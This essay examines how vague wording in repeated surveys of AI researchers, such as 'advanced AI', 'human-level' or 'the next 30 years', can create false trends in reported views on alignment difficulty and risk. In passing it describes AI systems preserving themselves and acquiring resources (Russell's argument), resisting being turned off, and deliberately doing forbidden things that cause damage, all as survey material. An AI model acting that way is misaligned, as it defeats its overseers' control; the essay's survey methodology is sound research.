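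But respondents could also have pictured the same machine in both questions and thought about it more carefully in one. Someone who has just considered surgeons and AI researchers, and then tried to name one of the last jobs to be automated, has obstacles in mind that might not occur to someone who reads only "every task". In that case respondents gave different estimates for the same system, and the gap isn't evidence that they pictured different ones.

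Grace and colleagues write that the gap would be a framing effect if both questions refer to the same event, but that respondents may see the two events as less closely connected. They also point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so someone who expects a war or a long economic crisis had a reason to give a later date for occupations. Also, only the occupations question followed a series of questions about particular jobs.

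Another comparison in the 2023 wave supports this caution, because it shows that a large wording effect doesn't have to mean that people picture different systems. All respondents to the HLMI question read the same definition, but the organisers asked half of them for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half for the chance by a given year. An even chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The gap between tasks and occupations is bigger, at a factor of almost four, but some of it could also come from how the question was asked rather than from what people pictured.

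The 2016 results by region are in some ways better evidence that people picture different things. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia put HLMI 30 years away, and those with one from North America put it 74 years away. The two groups were much closer on particular jobs, giving 10.2 and 10.6 years for truck drivers, 31 and 41 for surgeons, and 109 and 124 for AI researchers. Distance in time alone can't explain the wide gap on HLMI, since both groups thought the automation of AI research was further off and nearly agreed about it. A plausible explanation is that respondents share a clearer idea of what an AI researcher does than of what "every task" includes.

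The pattern isn't perfect, because the North American estimate for shop assistants was also twice the Asian one (20 years against 10). The two groups also differed by more than sixty years on when all occupations would be automated, and regional differences in general optimism about AI could account for some of that. The samples were also small. Still, one would expect this kind of result if a broad definition let people picture different systems.

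Respondents don't seem to notice how much they disagree. AI Impacts found that more than half of those it asked in 2016 thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, although the forecasts varied enormously. A researcher who assumes that her colleagues picture the same systems she does has little reason to describe them in a survey answer. Asked what misunderstandings lay behind public concern about AI, 74 people described one. Ten of them said that people overestimate the state of the art, and another nine said that people underestimate how far AI is from being general. So some researchers already suspected that other people had the wrong systems in mind.

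### Researchers who think AGI already exists

In a Cybernews poll of October 2026, 23 of 103 respondents (22.3%) said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained human on "a wide range of intellectual tasks", including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. According to Playtech, the respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including papers without peer review. Even if they had been a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 31%.

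In the sample, 52.4% said that reaching AGI will take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough. Someone who believes AGI still needs a breakthrough presumably pictures something other than a current chatbot, but some of the 23 people may well have such a chatbot in mind. About six people also said that artificial superintelligence already exists, under a definition that required it to considerably exceed the best human experts across many fields.

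Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* interprets the answers about AGI as a sign of continuing disagreement over its definition and how mature it is. The poll can't separate these two kinds of disagreement. Two researchers might answer differently because one considers "a wide range of intellectual tasks" a low bar that current models clear easily, while the other thinks the phrase demands more. They might also agree on what the phrase means but disagree about whether the models fail too often on unfamiliar work to qualify.

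Polls about AGI are even harder to compare because they define it differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, defined AGI as a system better at scientific and technological research than the best human scientists. A model could meet Cybernews's definition years before it met this one.

### From differences within a wave to drift between waves

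These AI results come from comparing people or wordings, mostly within a single wave. They are strong evidence that respondents don't all picture the same system, and weaker evidence that the wording influences which system they picture. A false trend also requires the mix of systems respondents picture to change between waves.

The mix of systems that respondents picture is unlikely to have stayed constant. In 2016, almost no one could have pointed to an existing program that did a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained person. If a noticeable share of researchers now say they can, at least those researchers can picture a real product instead of only a hypothetical one.

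Even that doesn't establish the kind of drift that would create a false trend. A researcher may have imagined a machine of a certain capability in 2016 and recognised it in a product ten years later. Her picture of it is now much more detailed, but the level of capability is the same, so any change in her estimate of the risk is a change in belief. Repeating the Cybernews question every year would track how many researchers think AGI has arrived, but it couldn't distinguish her from a colleague who now applies the term to less capable machines than before.

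Only a direct question about which system people pictured could show whether their reference points moved, and no published survey on alignment appears to have asked one in successive waves. The closest is the Pew poll on what Americans think of as AI, but it doesn't show what alignment researchers picture when they read "advanced AI".

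## Checking a questionnaire for wording that can drift

Survey organisers have to decide what the trend should measure before they look for vague words. If they want to know whether researchers have changed their minds about alignment, they need to describe the same level of capability in every wave. They should ask about the most capable systems of the day if they want to know whether alignment is keeping pace with capability. In that case, the question is meant to cover different systems as AI advances.

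### When the referent should move

One could object that the systems "advanced AI" refers to at the time of each survey are usually the ones that matter, because people are exposed to the systems that companies actually build. A regulator in 2026 has little use for an estimate of how hard it would be to align the best system of 2016. The crude death rate is useful for the same reason. A hospital planner needs to know how many people will die, even if the number is rising only because the population is getting older.

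A question about a fixed capability level can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose that between two waves every respondent lowers their estimate of the risk of alignment failure from 20% to 15% for a system that can do day-long tasks, and from 35% to 30% for one that can do month-long tasks. Both series show a five-point improvement. But if the best existing system could do day-long tasks in wave 1 and month-long tasks in wave 2, the estimated risk from the best system rose from 20% to 30%. A regulator would want to know that alignment research made progress but capability grew faster.

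Questions that specify a fixed level of AI capability also go out of date. Once a system at that level is in everyday use, respondents are mostly reporting what has already happened, and we learn little from the series about the systems people still worry about.

These are good reasons to ask explicitly about the best existing system rather than keep asking about "advanced AI". The system that respondents picture when they read "advanced AI" can become less capable while real systems become more capable, so the average answer could move in the wrong direction even for someone who wants to track the frontier.

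So the objection holds when respondents know to answer about the best system existing on a stated date, and the organisers record which system that was. The organisers also have to say whether unreleased models count, since staff at an AI company may know of a more capable system than anyone outside does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers an open question of this kind from late 2025, in which panelists predicted the best accuracy that any model would reach on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The best model changes from year to year, as everyone expects, but the measure stays the same as long as nobody changes the problems.

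A frontier series alone still can't show why its results changed. In the example, the ten-point rise combines a 15-point increase from moving to a riskier system with a five-point fall in the estimate for that system. Organisers with room for two questions should ask about both a fixed level and the frontier. If they have room for only one, they should choose based on the claim they hope to report. They need a fixed level to report that "researchers have become more optimistic" and the frontier to report that "alignment is falling behind".

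### Words that follow the frontier

The meanings of "advanced", "state of the art" and "future AI" depend on when someone reads them. To spot such a phrase, an organiser can write down the system that a respondent would probably have named as an example in each past wave of the survey. If the example changes between waves, the phrase's meaning can drift.

Even an organiser who defines terms carefully can miss these words. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field defined AGI by the research ability of the best human scientists, because he wanted a concrete benchmark that still left room for different ideas of superhuman AI. But only two of the nine statements his respondents rated contain the term "AGI". Four others refer to "future AIs", "advanced AI", "our AIs" and "sufficiently advanced AIs", which the definition doesn't cover.

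In Field's survey, for example, 35% of respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". That is almost obvious for a customer-service chatbot, but much less so for a system that could copy itself to other computers. One respondent complained that people wrongly assume warnings of catastrophe are only about large language models. Field concludes that some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what AI is. His respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

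Field connects these clusters to a distinction by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take an engineering approach reason from current systems, while people who take a philosophical approach think about the limit of very advanced ones. If that is right, drift would mostly affect the first group, because their starting point changes with every new model. Field has published only one wave, but a repeat of the survey could test whether that group's answers change more.

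Even the two statements about AGI contain wording that can drift. In one, respondents judged whether "existing ML paradigms" (ML is machine learning) can produce AGI, and 27% agreed. If a new way of training models became standard next year, it would count as existing in the next wave, so agreement could rise even if nobody had become more confident in the old methods. Naming the methods in the statement would prevent this.

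A term can also be deliberately vague. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on a set of statements. One was that "robust alignment" requires some intervention during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One commenter leaned towards agreeing because of evidence from current systems. Another called it the wrong question, because he expected no current approach to work and thought that whatever did work would look completely different. Next year's models could change the first commenter's answer but probably not the second's.

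Tidmarsh explained that "robust alignment" was deliberately vague, so that people could apply their own views about how hard alignment is. That is reasonable for a poll meant to start a discussion, but it would be a problem in a repeated survey, because a respondent who came to see alignment as harder would also be answering about a more demanding kind of alignment.

The three organisers work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings. CaML's later *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* included statements about a "post-AGI" world. One reader objected that such a world might already exist or might never come, depending on the definition. He also couldn't tell whether a statement that benchmarks will become "useless" meant 90% or 99.9% of benchmarks, or which year's. His answers could range from strong disagreement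 to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He advised CaML to make each question precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting site that has to be able to settle its questions.

An organiser replied that clearer questions might be less accessible, and the critic had already conceded that fewer people would take part. That loss would matter, because the polls drew 1,444 votes on 15 statements, about 96 per statement, and a page of definitions might have halved that. Accepting vaguer wording to get more responses could be justified in a single poll, but over several waves a larger sample doesn't help if nobody knows what the respondents had in mind.

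Respondents' comments are one of the easiest ways to notice ambiguous wording. One person took a statement that animal suffering "will not persist" to mean that all of it would end, which would require the end of animal life, while the survey's organisers meant a very large reduction. Another respondent said they had changed an answer "quite a lot" after learning what the organisers had meant. The organisers also added clarifications after hearing from a panel of 14 researchers, who had answered first. The panel and the wider community therefore read different text, which could explain some of the differences between their answers.

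### "Human-level", and which humans

Organisers often try to define the level of capability by comparing AI with people, but people's abilities vary widely. METR describes a framework that classes ChatGPT and Gemini as "Emerging AGI" because they fall short of the median skilled human in most domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) criticises the way the criteria shift whenever AI masters another task, and proposes a well-educated adult as the standard. Field uses the best human scientists. If a question says only "human-level", a respondent can assume any of these standards, and can assume a different one in the next survey.

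A question that names the people an AI must outperform can still drift, because what those people can do changes. Scientists using AI tools may get more done in 2030 than the best scientists did in 2025, so a machine would have to do more to beat them. An organiser can catch this by checking whether the question specifies the group, the year and the tools they may use.

The Forecasting Research Institute came close to this in the AGI question it gave its expert panel in spring 2026. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The definition fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, so better-equipped professionals in 2035 won't raise it.

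The definition also says that running the system may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour, but it doesn't specify which year's wages to use. If competition from AI pushed wages down, the same system at the same price could stop qualifying. Adding "at 2025 wages" would prevent this. A footnote to the institute's post describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so anyone comparing survey waves should work from the questionnaire rather than a summary of the results.

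### Periods and comparisons that move

"The next 30 years" means 2016 to 2046 in a survey run in 2016, but 2026 to 2056 in one run in 2026. Writing out the calendar years for each wave makes this shift visible, and it matters because the later period includes systems that the earlier one left out. CaML told respondents to read forward-looking claims as being about "roughly the next 2 years" unless a statement said otherwise. AI changes so fast that even two such periods starting a year apart could contain quite different systems.

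An ordinary phrase can hide a time window. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". A researcher who expects AGI in 2040 and worries only about things less than ten years off would agree with this statement in 2025, when she expects AGI in 15 years, and disagree in 2031, when she expects it in nine. Neither her forecast nor her attitude to risk would have changed.

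Naming a calendar date keeps a question's end point the same each time it is asked. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The respondents and the target year were the same both times, so a change in either can't explain the rise.

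Even with the date fixed at 2040, the respondents may have pictured a more capable AI than they did nine months before. For a question about AI's impact, this is a real change of belief, because they are partly predicting how capable AI will be by then. If they had been asked how hard it will be to align the AI of 2040, the same rise could have come from their expecting a more capable AI, even if they had not changed their minds about how hard any given AI is to align.

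The meaning of a comparison drifts when the thing being compared against changes. The AI Impacts question that ranks alignment against "other problems" in AI is one example, and CaML's polls contain others. One CaML statement is that alignment to specific values is "underrated in research relative to control". If research groups moved half their staff from control to values, a respondent whose view of the ideal split hadn't changed might stop agreeing. Her new answer would be correct, but it wouldn't mean that she values work on values less.

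Even within one wave, respondents may answer the same question with different comparisons in mind. In the community poll, answers varied most on the statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, with a standard deviation of 3.1 on a scale from −5 to +5. CaML suspects that some people who agreed meant neglected relative to the moral stakes, while people who disagreed were comparing the community with the general public. The comments support this reading, but CaML didn't ask everyone what they were comparing. An organiser can find such phrases by looking for words like "neglected", "underrated" or "harder" and asking "compared with what?".

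### Questions that a future panel will settle

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and in what year they would expect this if it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050. This wording makes it possible to score the forecasts, but the answers mix what respondents think about AI with what they think about the panel.

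The blogger titotal worked out what this meant for an earlier question in the series. Panelists had to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid". The institute's report first presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected the text after criticism. At least one panelist admitted he had misread the question.

To see why the two numbers differ, suppose someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If she expects the panel to judge correctly 90% of the time, whether progress is rapid or slow, her probability that it will declare progress rapid is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 28%. If she thinks the panel tends to overstate progress, so that it still recognizes rapid progress 90% of the time but has a 20% chance of declaring slow progress rapid, her probability is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If she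 changes from the first opinion of the panel to the second between two waves, her answer rises by about eight points even though her view of AI hasn't changed.

The AGI question has the same weakness, and its panel may have quite different members by 2050. A precise definition reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the members will have less to argue about but could still disagree.

The institute reasonably defends asking experts to predict what their peers will say. Experts have little reason to be careful with a forecast that nobody can score, and the question separates the panel's likely judgement from the opinion of one stubborn member. But as titotal replied, a single answer can't show whether it reflects the respondent's own view of progress or their beliefs about the panel. He suggests asking first for the respondent's own probability of rapid progress, and then for what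 the panel will say. The first answer belongs in the trend, and the second can be scored. If the two start to move apart, respondents' opinions of the panel have probably changed.

### Descriptions of what the system can do

A question can also spell out the capability. METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted social effects and faster progress if one of several hypothetical scenarios came true. Such questions separate how capable AI will become from what would follow if it did, which a question about "future AI" mixes together.

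Descriptions can drift as well, though usually less. If a question gives only a minimum, as the HLMI definition does, respondents can picture different systems above it, and if it names a benchmark, somebody may revise the benchmark. Long descriptions can cause other errors. The institute's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress runs to three and a half pages, mostly scenarios, and doesn't remind respondents at the end what they have to predict. titotal thinks this is one reason people misread it. Think-aloud tests like those AI Impacts runs before launching a survey would reveal both problems.

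### Drift within one evening

In the Harvard study of March 2026, audience members answered the same question shortly before and after a roughly hour-long event. The question asked about extinction or severe disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", which the checks above would class as a frontier phrase with no specified level of capability. Models don't improve much in an hour, so the usual cause of drift was absent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both times.

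This is probably largely a change in belief, but the event might also have changed what kind of AI people pictured. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the study, gave a talk on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity, and the discussion afterwards was about superintelligence. Someone who arrived with chatbots in mind may have left thinking about a far more powerful machine.

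The pattern across the audience could reflect changed beliefs or a changed understanding of the question. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, 60% gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one. Newcomers had more arguments to learn, but they were also more likely to learn what kind of system the speaker was worried about. The study treats the audience's greater confidence as a sign that people updated their beliefs, but people also become more confident when they understand what a question is about. Describing a superintelligent system in both questionnaires would have made it much easier to tell the two explanations apart.

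### Rewriting a vague question

The question "How hard will it be to align advanced AI over the next ten years, compared with other problems in AI?" has several of these faults. If the organisers want to measure changes in belief, they need "advanced AI" to mean a fixed level of capability.

| Words in the question | What can change between waves | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "advanced AI" | The system that respondents picture | A described system, with a minimum and a maximum |
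| "over the next ten years" | The calendar years covered | The system's first year of use |
| "compared with other problems in AI" | Which problems are still unsolved | A probability, with no comparison |
| "align" | What counts as failure | A described event |

The new version could read: "Suppose a company builds an AI system that can do any computer-based job at least as well as the median professional did it in 2025 without AI tools, but no better than the best professional did. The company trains the system with the best alignment methods published by the date of this survey, and uses it for its own work for a year. How likely is it that the system deliberately does something its developers have forbidden and causes more than $1 billion of damage, in 2025 prices?"

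The phrase about the best published methods is the only one whose meaning still changes between waves, and it should change. If better methods lead respondents to lower their estimates for the same system, the trend reflects the progress that people hope to see. Without that phrase, some respondents would assume today's methods and others would assume methods that nobody has invented yet.

The rewrite has several significant drawbacks. It takes far longer to read, so more people may skip it. It leaves out superhuman systems, which worry many researchers most. It also describes an unlikely system, since real ones tend to be much better than professionals at some tasks and worse at others. Respondents who find the description implausible may go back to using their own idea of advanced AI. And because the rewrite counts only damage, a company that caught a badly aligned system in time would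 count as a success, so the answers partly reflect security as well as alignment.

It also can't show whether alignment is keeping up with the most capable systems. For that, the organisers could add a second version about the most capable system any company had released by a stated date, and record its name in each wave. Neither version continues the old series, because nobody knows which systems the earlier respondents had in mind.

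## Reading an existing series: AI researchers' answers from 2016 to 2024

Most claims about how AI researchers' views of alignment have changed rest on the AI Impacts series. Its answers can't show referent drift directly, but each possible explanation for a trend would lead us to expect answers to change at different times and alongside different other answers. The organisers have published enough results to check several of these expectations.

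### The questions on Russell's argument

Respondents first read a short version of Stuart Russell's argument. He argues that the danger of highly advanced AI comes from its ability to make high-quality decisions, not from consciousness. The goals people give a system may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down. He adds that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. Respondents then answer whether this is an important problem and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is.

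The 2016 answers come from Grace and colleagues, and the later ones from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and the AI Impacts page on the 2023 wave.

| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| | Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| | Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
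| | Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| | Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| How valuable is it to work on today? | Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| | Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| | As valuable as other problems | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| | More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| | Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |
| How hard is it? | Much easier | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| | Easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
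| | As hard as other problems | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| | Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| | Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |

Portfolio's account of the 2024 wave omits these three questions, so extending the table requires the organisers' own September 2026 report.

In 2016, 33% of respondents rated the alignment problem as harder or much harder than other problems in AI. In both 2022 and 2023, 57% did. Scoring the answers from 1 for "much easier" to 5 for "much harder" gives averages of 3.1 in 2016 and 3.6 in both later years. The whole rise had happened by the summer of 2022.

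### The other questions

The same questionnaires cover outcomes, timing and research priorities. A dash in the table below marks a figure that isn't in AI Impacts' 2022 page or Portfolio's report on 2024.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that HLMI's long-run effect is "extremely bad", median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| The same, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% | – |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment, median | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
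| The same, mean | not asked | – | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Chance that inability to control AI causes it, median | not asked | 10% | 10% | – |
| The same, mean | not asked | – | 19.4% | – |
| Share who want society to prioritise safety research more | 49% | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Year with an even chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with an even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

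Some of these figures differ slightly between sources. The 2016 share who wanted more safety research is 48% in the text by Grace and colleagues, 47% from adding up the entries in their table, and 49% on AI Impacts' 2022 page. The HLMI date from the 2022 survey is 2060 in the published paper and 2059 on that page. These differences are too small to matter here, but mixing sources could create a false trend of one or two points.

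A bigger mistake can come from confusing the forecast date with the number of years until that date. AI Impacts describes the HLMI forecast as about eight years shorter in 2022 than in 2016, because the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date itself moved earlier by only a year or two.

### ChatGPT came too late

ChatGPT can't have caused the rise in the rated difficulty of alignment, because the 2022 wave closed on 3 August, almost four months before ChatGPT launched. By the next wave, in October 2023, respondents had also had GPT-4 for half a year. They had clearly noticed, because they expected HLMI 13 years sooner than the 2022 respondents did, but the share who rated alignment as harder than other problems had not changed.

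Between 2016 and 2022, by contrast, the HLMI date barely moved, while the share of researchers who considered alignment harder rose by 24 points. The change in their views doesn't seem to have come from a sense that powerful AI was suddenly close.

The value question is a partial exception. The share of researchers who consider work on the problem at least as valuable as work on other problems rose from 36% to 60%, and then to 70% in 2023. The question asks about the value of working on the problem "today", and a researcher who thinks HLMI is 24 years away has more reason to start now than one who thinks it's 37 years away, even if both consider the problem equally hard. This would explain why ratings of value kept rising after ChatGPT when ratings of difficulty and importance didn't, although other explanations are possible.

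Support for safety research also rose early. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine learning researchers that came out 18 months before ChatGPT, found that 68% wanted AI safety prioritised more. It described safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", which is hard to object to. AI Impacts' definition instead covers research aimed mainly at minimising risks and lists existential risks as an example. The milder description may have attracted some of the extra support, so the 68% doesn't show exactly how far opinion had moved by then.

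AI Impacts changed its wording slightly in 2023 by adding work on bias and fairness to its examples of safety research. This might have won over a few people who care about bias but not about extinction. The total rose by only one point, so the change can't have made much difference unless support for the old definition fell at the same time.

The safety question also has a shifting baseline, because respondents compare against the amount of safety research at the time, which has grown a great deal since 2016. If respondents knew about that growth, the percentages understate the rise in the amount of research they consider right.

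### Whether different people answered

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise in difficulty. AI Impacts doesn't say how many people answered the Russell questions in 2022, but even if only 100 had answered in each of the first two waves, random sampling would rarely produce a difference of more than 13 or 14 points. The actual difference was 24. Because so few people answered in 2022, chance could explain the fall after that year in "among the most important" from 21% to 13%, and could easily explain the fall in "much harder" from 26% to 21%.

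The new publication venues can't explain the rise either. The organisers added them only in 2023, when the answers about difficulty had stopped changing, and authors from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

Nonresponse could matter more, since the response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17%, 15% and then 10%. But nonresponse bias produces a false trend only if it changes between waves. Suppose that 33% of all the researchers invited in 2022 considered alignment harder than other problems, just as in 2016. They would have made up 57% of the respondents only if about 29% of them had replied, compared with 11% of everyone else. The invitation didn't mention alignment, so it's hard to see why one group would be 2.7 times as likely to reply, or why this difference would have started only after 2016.

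The bias the organisers could measure looks fairly stable. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a random sample of people who hadn't replied, and had fewer citations. In 2023, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Junior researchers were therefore over-represented in both years, which affects the level of the answers more than the trend.

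Turnover in the field is a more plausible explanation. The organisers contacted 1,634 authors in 2016 and about 4,271 in 2022. Even if they had invited all 1,634 again, at least 62% of the 2022 invitees would have been new to the survey. Perhaps the researchers of 2016 never changed their minds, and younger colleagues who had heard about alignment as students outnumbered them. This would be a real change in the field's views, but the usual headline that researchers "have become more worried" would be misleading.

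In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly, compared with 51.4% of those with ten or more years in their field and 48% of those with twenty or more. Newer researchers were more worried, but not by very much. Turnover alone could raise the difficulty answers by 24 points only if newcomers differed from the people they replaced by at least that much, and by more if some of the old respondents stayed. So turnover probably explains only part of the rise, unless experience affects views of difficulty much more than views of outcomes.

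The best way to test whether turnover among respondents explains the rise is to survey the same people again. AI Impacts set up a matched panel in 2022. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a 2019 follow-up by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, and gave them the questions they had received before. Its page on the 2022 survey describes this design but gives no results. If the panel's difficulty ratings rose as much as everyone else's, that would rule out turnover as the main cause, but not drift in meaning.

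In 2019, Zhang and colleagues re-surveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents. In a group that small, the result moves by ten points if five people change their answers. Zhang and colleagues also reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable. Their full survey gave a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, while AI Impacts found 5% both before and after. A plot of the three medians would suggest that worry fell and then recovered, but the new wording might have produced the entire dip.

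### Harder than which problems?

The rise could also reflect changes in the list of other problems, if researchers had solved some, such as machine translation, that they once considered about as hard as alignment.

This is probably not the main cause, because responses to the importance question also changed, and most of the answers to that question involve no comparison. Solving machine translation would not give respondents a reason to think that Russell's argument points at a real problem. Yet between 2016 and 2022, the share who called the problem at least moderately important rose from 70% to 82%, and the share who called it at least very important rose from 39% to 58%.

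The timing doesn't fit this explanation well either. In the 14 months after the 2022 wave, new language models made rapid progress on essays, simple programming and open-ended questions, all on AI Impacts' list of milestones. Alignment should then have looked harder by comparison, but the ratings didn't change. One could reply that progress also has the opposite effect, because the problems that remain are harder. The comparison group may well have influenced the answers in both periods, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

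### How much drift the rise would require

Referent drift remains possible for 2016 to 2022. For it to explain the whole rise, at least 24% of respondents would have to give a different answer only because they pictured a different system. This minimum assumes that the system someone pictures completely determines their answer.

More realistically, suppose that in both years, 20% of people who picture a system a little better than today's call alignment harder than other problems, and 70% of people who picture a far more capable one do. To produce the 33% in 2016 and the 57% in 2022, the share of respondents picturing the more capable system must have risen from 26% to 74%. That's a large change, but it isn't absurd over six years in which AI went from playing Go to writing passable prose.

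It's harder to explain why drift would then have stopped. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the developments most likely to have changed which systems researchers picture, but the difficulty answers didn't move after those came out. Perhaps some respondents started to picture a chatbot instead of a hypothetical machine, while others started to picture something more powerful, and the two changes cancelled out. Respondents might also have pictured more capable systems but become more optimistic about each of them. The published results don't rule out either possibility, but both require two opposing changes that happened to be about the same size.

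The question's meaning may also drift less than the words "highly advanced AI" suggest, because respondents have just read about a system capable enough to protect its own existence and acquire resources. That description probably steers them away from the latest product, though it isn't a capability anchor, since it gives no level that anybody could check. But the argument also describes a system that optimises an explicit function. In 2016 that was a good description of programs that learned to play games by maximising a score. It fits a language model less naturally, so a respondent in 2023 may have had to imagine a different kind of machine from the ones she worked with.

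Most of the rise from 2016 to 2022 was probably a real change of opinion in the field, partly through turnover among researchers. Ratings of importance, value and difficulty all rose along with support for safety research, and drift in the meaning of "advanced AI" would have had to push all four in the same direction. The answers alone can't rule out such drift.

### Defined and undefined questions

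A more direct test is to compare answers to a question that defines the AI system with answers to one that leaves it open. A change in respondents' beliefs about alignment should affect both, while drift in the systems they picture should mostly affect answers to the open question. For example, if the answer to the open question rises by eight points and the answer to the defined question by five, drift might account for the three-point difference. This works only if the change in beliefs would have affected both answers equally, and if respondents' picture of the defined system hasn't drifted.

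The results from 2016 to 2023 look like what a drift in meaning would produce. Answers to the Russell questions, which leave the meaning of "highly advanced AI" open, changed a lot. But for the HLMI question, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9% in both years.

However, the 24 points are a share of respondents who chose certain words on a scale, while the 9% is an average probability. A researcher who decides that alignment is harder than she used to think may still expect somebody to solve it, so her first answer would change and her second wouldn't. The HLMI answers also changed more than the "extremely bad" figure suggests. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and the mean for the two bad categories combined rose from 23% in 2016 to 27% in 2023, with a peak of 31% in 2022. Answers to both kinds of question became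 more pessimistic, but there is no known way to convert points on one scale into points on the other.

The questions on extinction or disempowerment make a fairer comparison with the HLMI question, because respondents also estimate the probability of a terrible outcome. These questions refer to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" without defining the system. Between 2022 and 2023, their medians stayed at 5% and 10%. The HLMI median also stayed at 5%, but its mean fell from 14% to 9%. Answers to the HLMI question, which defines the system, changed more than answers to the open questions in the period when the best-known AI systems changed most.

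This counts against drift, but only weakly, because the 2022 sample for the general extinction question was small. The median could also have stayed at 5% while the answers on either side of it changed considerably, which can happen when many people give the same round number. In 2022, for instance, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at 0%, while 48% put it at 10% or more.

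If we apply the same diagnostic to dates, we find that forecasts moved more for vaguer targets. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for 32 narrow tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for the automation of all occupations moved 48 years earlier. One of the narrow tasks is to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, which is much less open to interpretation than "every task".

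Most of this contrast disappears when the changes are measured as a proportion of the expected wait. If respondents expected a task in 2030 when asked in 2022, and in 2029 when asked in 2023, the wait fell from eight years to six, or by a quarter. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, or by about a third. Respondents may have shortened all their forecasts by a similar proportion after a year of rapid progress. Some of the narrow tasks may also have been feasible already, so their dates could hardly move earlier.

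### Why a defined HLMI can drift too

Even perfectly matched questions can't be compared reliably across waves if respondents picture HLMI differently each time, and there is some evidence that they do. The organisers also ask how likely it is that machines will be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023. The question on HLMI's effect is about the "long run", so someone who expects vastly better machines to follow HLMI has a reason to answer about those machines. The system respondents have in mind when they answer the defined question may therefore also have become somewhat more capable.

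This change is small, and the median for the same event within two years stayed at 10% throughout. But the change means the defined question isn't a clean control. If both questions drift, comparing them cancels part of the drift, so it looks smaller than it is.

The organisers came close to testing the effect of the word "advanced" within the 2023 wave. The mean answer to the extinction question was 19.4% for the version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" and 16.2% for the version about "future AI advances". The first number shouldn't be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction.

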